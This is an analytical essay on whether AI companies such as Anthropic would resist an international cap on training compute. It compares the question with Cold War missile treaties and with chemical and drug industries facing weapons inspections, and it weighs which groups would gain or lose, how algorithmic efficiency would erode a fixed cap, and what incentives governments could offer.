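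Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, which gave many investors a stake in its growth. These investors have little power to make the company oppose an international limit, because the co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board. Investors could still lobby Congress themselves.

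### Rivalry, expertise and speed

AI companies disagree openly about regulation, and their money supported both sides in the 2026 elections. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) describes a rare moment in September when the major laboratories agreed on the need to slow down, but notes that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. This division weakens resistance, because a company that wants a common limit can contradict one that calls it unworkable. Anthropic would also find it awkward to deny the danger, since *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company tells investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

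Companies that support limits may still refuse to slow down alone. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will pace development only if the whole industry does. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the statement AI company employees published in July, says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally.

Governments probably depend on AI companies' expertise more than Nixon depended on Bell Laboratories'. When Bell criticized Safeguard, the White House could check Bell's arguments against those of the Army and White House science advisers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimates that governing the most advanced AI mainly means governing five to ten of the world's biggest companies. Officials would need those companies' help to define a limit, which would let the companies quietly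 weaken it.

The same concentration would make a limit easier to enforce. Many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each type of equipment that the main nuclear export-control group restricts has 6 to 59 manufacturers. Belfield also expects AI companies to need help from intelligence agencies to protect their models from foreign governments, so the companies and their own governments would depend on each other.

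AI changes much faster than missiles did. Negotiators took two and a half years to produce the ABM Treaty. Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, the compute needed would fall to about a sixteenth during talks of that length. This makes resistance more effective, because a company could weaken a limit just by prolonging the negotiations.

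### Who would lose from a cap on training compute

A cap on training compute would forbid training a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists four proposals with strict caps, one at 10²⁴ operations, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. The lowest cap would allow a twentieth of that amount and the highest about 50 times as much.

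The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes the lowest cap. Barnett bases his own plan on it and would let companies keep running their existing models because he does not think they are dangerous enough to ban. The table shows the likely effects of such a cap.

| Group | What it would lose | What it would keep |
|---|---|---|
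| Leading AI developers | Larger new models and the growth they were expected to bring | Sales of existing models |
| Developers that are behind | The chance to train a model as large as the leaders' | Smaller models and better methods |
| Chipmakers | Most orders for training chips | Orders for chips that run models |
| Cloud companies | Future expansion for training | Existing contracts, if customers can pay |
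| Business users | Some future improvements | The tools they already have |
| AI researchers | Work on making models more capable in general | Safety research and narrow applications |

Anthropic's accounts show why a leading developer might gain from a cap at first. In the first half of 2026 it spent $2.4 billion on computing to serve customers and $9.7 billion on computing to develop future models. A cap would remove the need for much of the development spending while the company kept selling its existing models.

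But Anthropic has already committed to buying far more computing, and it might not be able to cancel. A cap would also block its main plan for growth. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic plans to automate AI research so that models help build their successors, and it says it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails. A cap that also bound those rivals would remove that fear, but it would not provide the money for the computing.

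Companies that are behind would have more reason than the leaders to object to a cap on training. If the leaders could keep running models that nobody else may train, the cap would protect their position. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. China could therefore see such a cap as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan, as a way to preserve an American lead.

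### Progress that a cap would leave free

A compute cap would also shift companies' efforts to whatever it left unrestricted, much as the superpowers added warheads while an agreement froze their missile launchers. Finke points out that AI would keep improving under a cap because companies could still use better training data and algorithms. They could also run a finished model for longer on each problem, which often improves its answers. The draft treaty tries to close one gap by limiting further training of existing models to 10²³ operations.

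Better algorithms would steadily weaken a fixed cap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needed 10,000 advanced chips in 2022. If efficiency triples each year, that model would need only about 1,000 in 2024. At the same rate, developers could match GPT-4 with a twentieth of its training compute in less than three years, so even the strictest cap, 10²⁴ operations, would by now permit a new model about as good as GPT-4. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under that cap in a little over four years, or in 14 months at the highest estimate of efficiency gains, sixtyfold a year.

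A cap might slow the search for better algorithms, since researchers need computing power for experiments. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) tested this idea on 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the training compute of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Nine needed almost no compute. Barnett counted only published experiments, so the true requirements may have been higher, but researchers working under a cap would have a strong reason to use less.

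Both the draft treaty and Barnett's 2026 plan would restrict some AI research as well as training. The comparison with missile defense fails here because the ABM Treaty permitted research, which kept contractors employed for decades and gave them less reason to fight the treaty. An AI agreement that allowed all research would keep companies content but would soon stop limiting what they could build.

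### Chemical and drug companies under inspection

Governments would probably need to inspect data centers to enforce a cap, so commercial industries that have faced arms inspectors are another useful precedent. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), from the Washington think tank CNAS, counts the bans on chemical and biological weapons among the most successful arms agreements, despite some violations. It attributes such successes mainly to how states view a weapon and whether they can agree on clear rules and check compliance. Manufacturers' interests are not among its main factors. Even so, the chemical industry is remembered for supporting inspections and the drug industry for opposing them.

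The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, requires many civilian plants to declare certain chemicals and admit international inspectors. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, advised the negotiators for years, and companies hosted trial inspections. The association then lobbied for the treaty, and the Senate approved it 74 to 26 in April 1997. Members restrict trade in some chemicals with nonmembers, and the association warned that American companies could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States stayed out.

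The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without any inspections. From 1995 to 2001, governments negotiated a protocol to add them. PhRMA, the trade group for American drug companies, objected to routine visits to plants under no suspicion because it feared inspectors would learn trade secrets. In July 2001 the George W. Bush administration rejected the draft, and the talks collapsed.

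Drug companies feared the theft of their production strains, because microbes reproduce and a stolen sample could give away years of work. Chemical companies had secrets too, but they had helped design inspections that protected those secrets. They also stood to lose exports if the United States stayed out of the chemical weapons treaty, while drug companies faced no comparable penalty.

The chemical and drug companies' reputations also reflect what their government wanted. The Reagan and first Bush administrations had promoted a chemical weapons ban, so chemical companies were supporting official policy. The second Bush administration opposed the biological protocol partly because it doubted that inspections would catch cheats and wanted to protect its biological defense work. It might have rejected the protocol even if drug companies had supported it.

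An AI company's trained model is more like a drug company's microbe than a chemical company's bulk product, because anyone who copies the file has the whole model. Inspectors who checked only the chips would pose less of a threat to the model's secrecy. Governments could also adopt a trade penalty like the chemical treaty's. Belfield suggests allowing only countries with approved safety rules to import advanced chips, which would give companies a reason to want their government to join the agreement. But neither weapons treaty limited most of what the inspected companies sold, whereas a compute cap would restrict an AI company's main product.

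### Whether governments could accommodate AI companies

During the Cold War, when a contractor lost an order for one weapon, the government could offer it an order for another. The closest AI counterpart is Belfield's proposed partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, which would carry out the largest training runs under government control. The partnership could employ the companies' researchers but could hardly replace their customers. Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 as $16.8 billion, an annual rate of about $67 billion. Anthropic's revenue alone is thus roughly 70 percent of what the Congressional Budget Office expects the United States to spend each year on its entire nuclear force.

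This is the best argument that AI companies would be harder to accommodate than contractors. But governments would not have to replace all of that revenue if companies could keep selling the models they already have. SALT II similarly left existing American forces almost untouched. Such an exemption could be worth far more to AI companies than any government contract.

Exempting existing models would become riskier the longer governments took to agree on a cap. Barnett notes that training an advanced model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run it afterward. If companies had already trained a dangerous model when the cap took effect, governments would have to monitor everyone able to run it.

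Governments could also offer companies something in return for accepting limits. Belfield proposes giving companies access to advanced chips if they accept oversight. Congress could replace state rules with the single national law that many companies want. Extra chips would need careful limits, since a company could use them for the research that makes a cap less effective.

Conversion should be easier for AI companies than it was for missile makers, because they already know how to sell to civilian customers. Researchers could move from building larger models to safety work or specialized products. The terms for ending a cap could encourage this. Finke proposes that a new organization decide when development can safely resume, and he expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet its conditions. He also warns that they might satisfy the wording without making AI safer.

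Some AI companies might welcome a cap that applied to everyone. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes AI development as a contest in which each developer gains by continuing, no matter what the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. A company in that position can sincerely support a binding limit and still refuse to slow down alone. Contractors never had this reason to support a treaty, because a limit on Soviet missiles did not help their sales. But on most of the eight points he compares, Dasdan judges the conditions for cooperation on AI to be worse than those behind successful arms control agreements.

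The evidence that AI companies would accept a common limit is mostly public statements, and they have reasons to resist one, including signed contracts worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The companies' leaders may also have a mild limit in mind. Amodei wrote that progress "will still seem fast" at the slower pace he wants. A company with that view could support a cap of 10²⁷ operations and still oppose one of 10²⁴.
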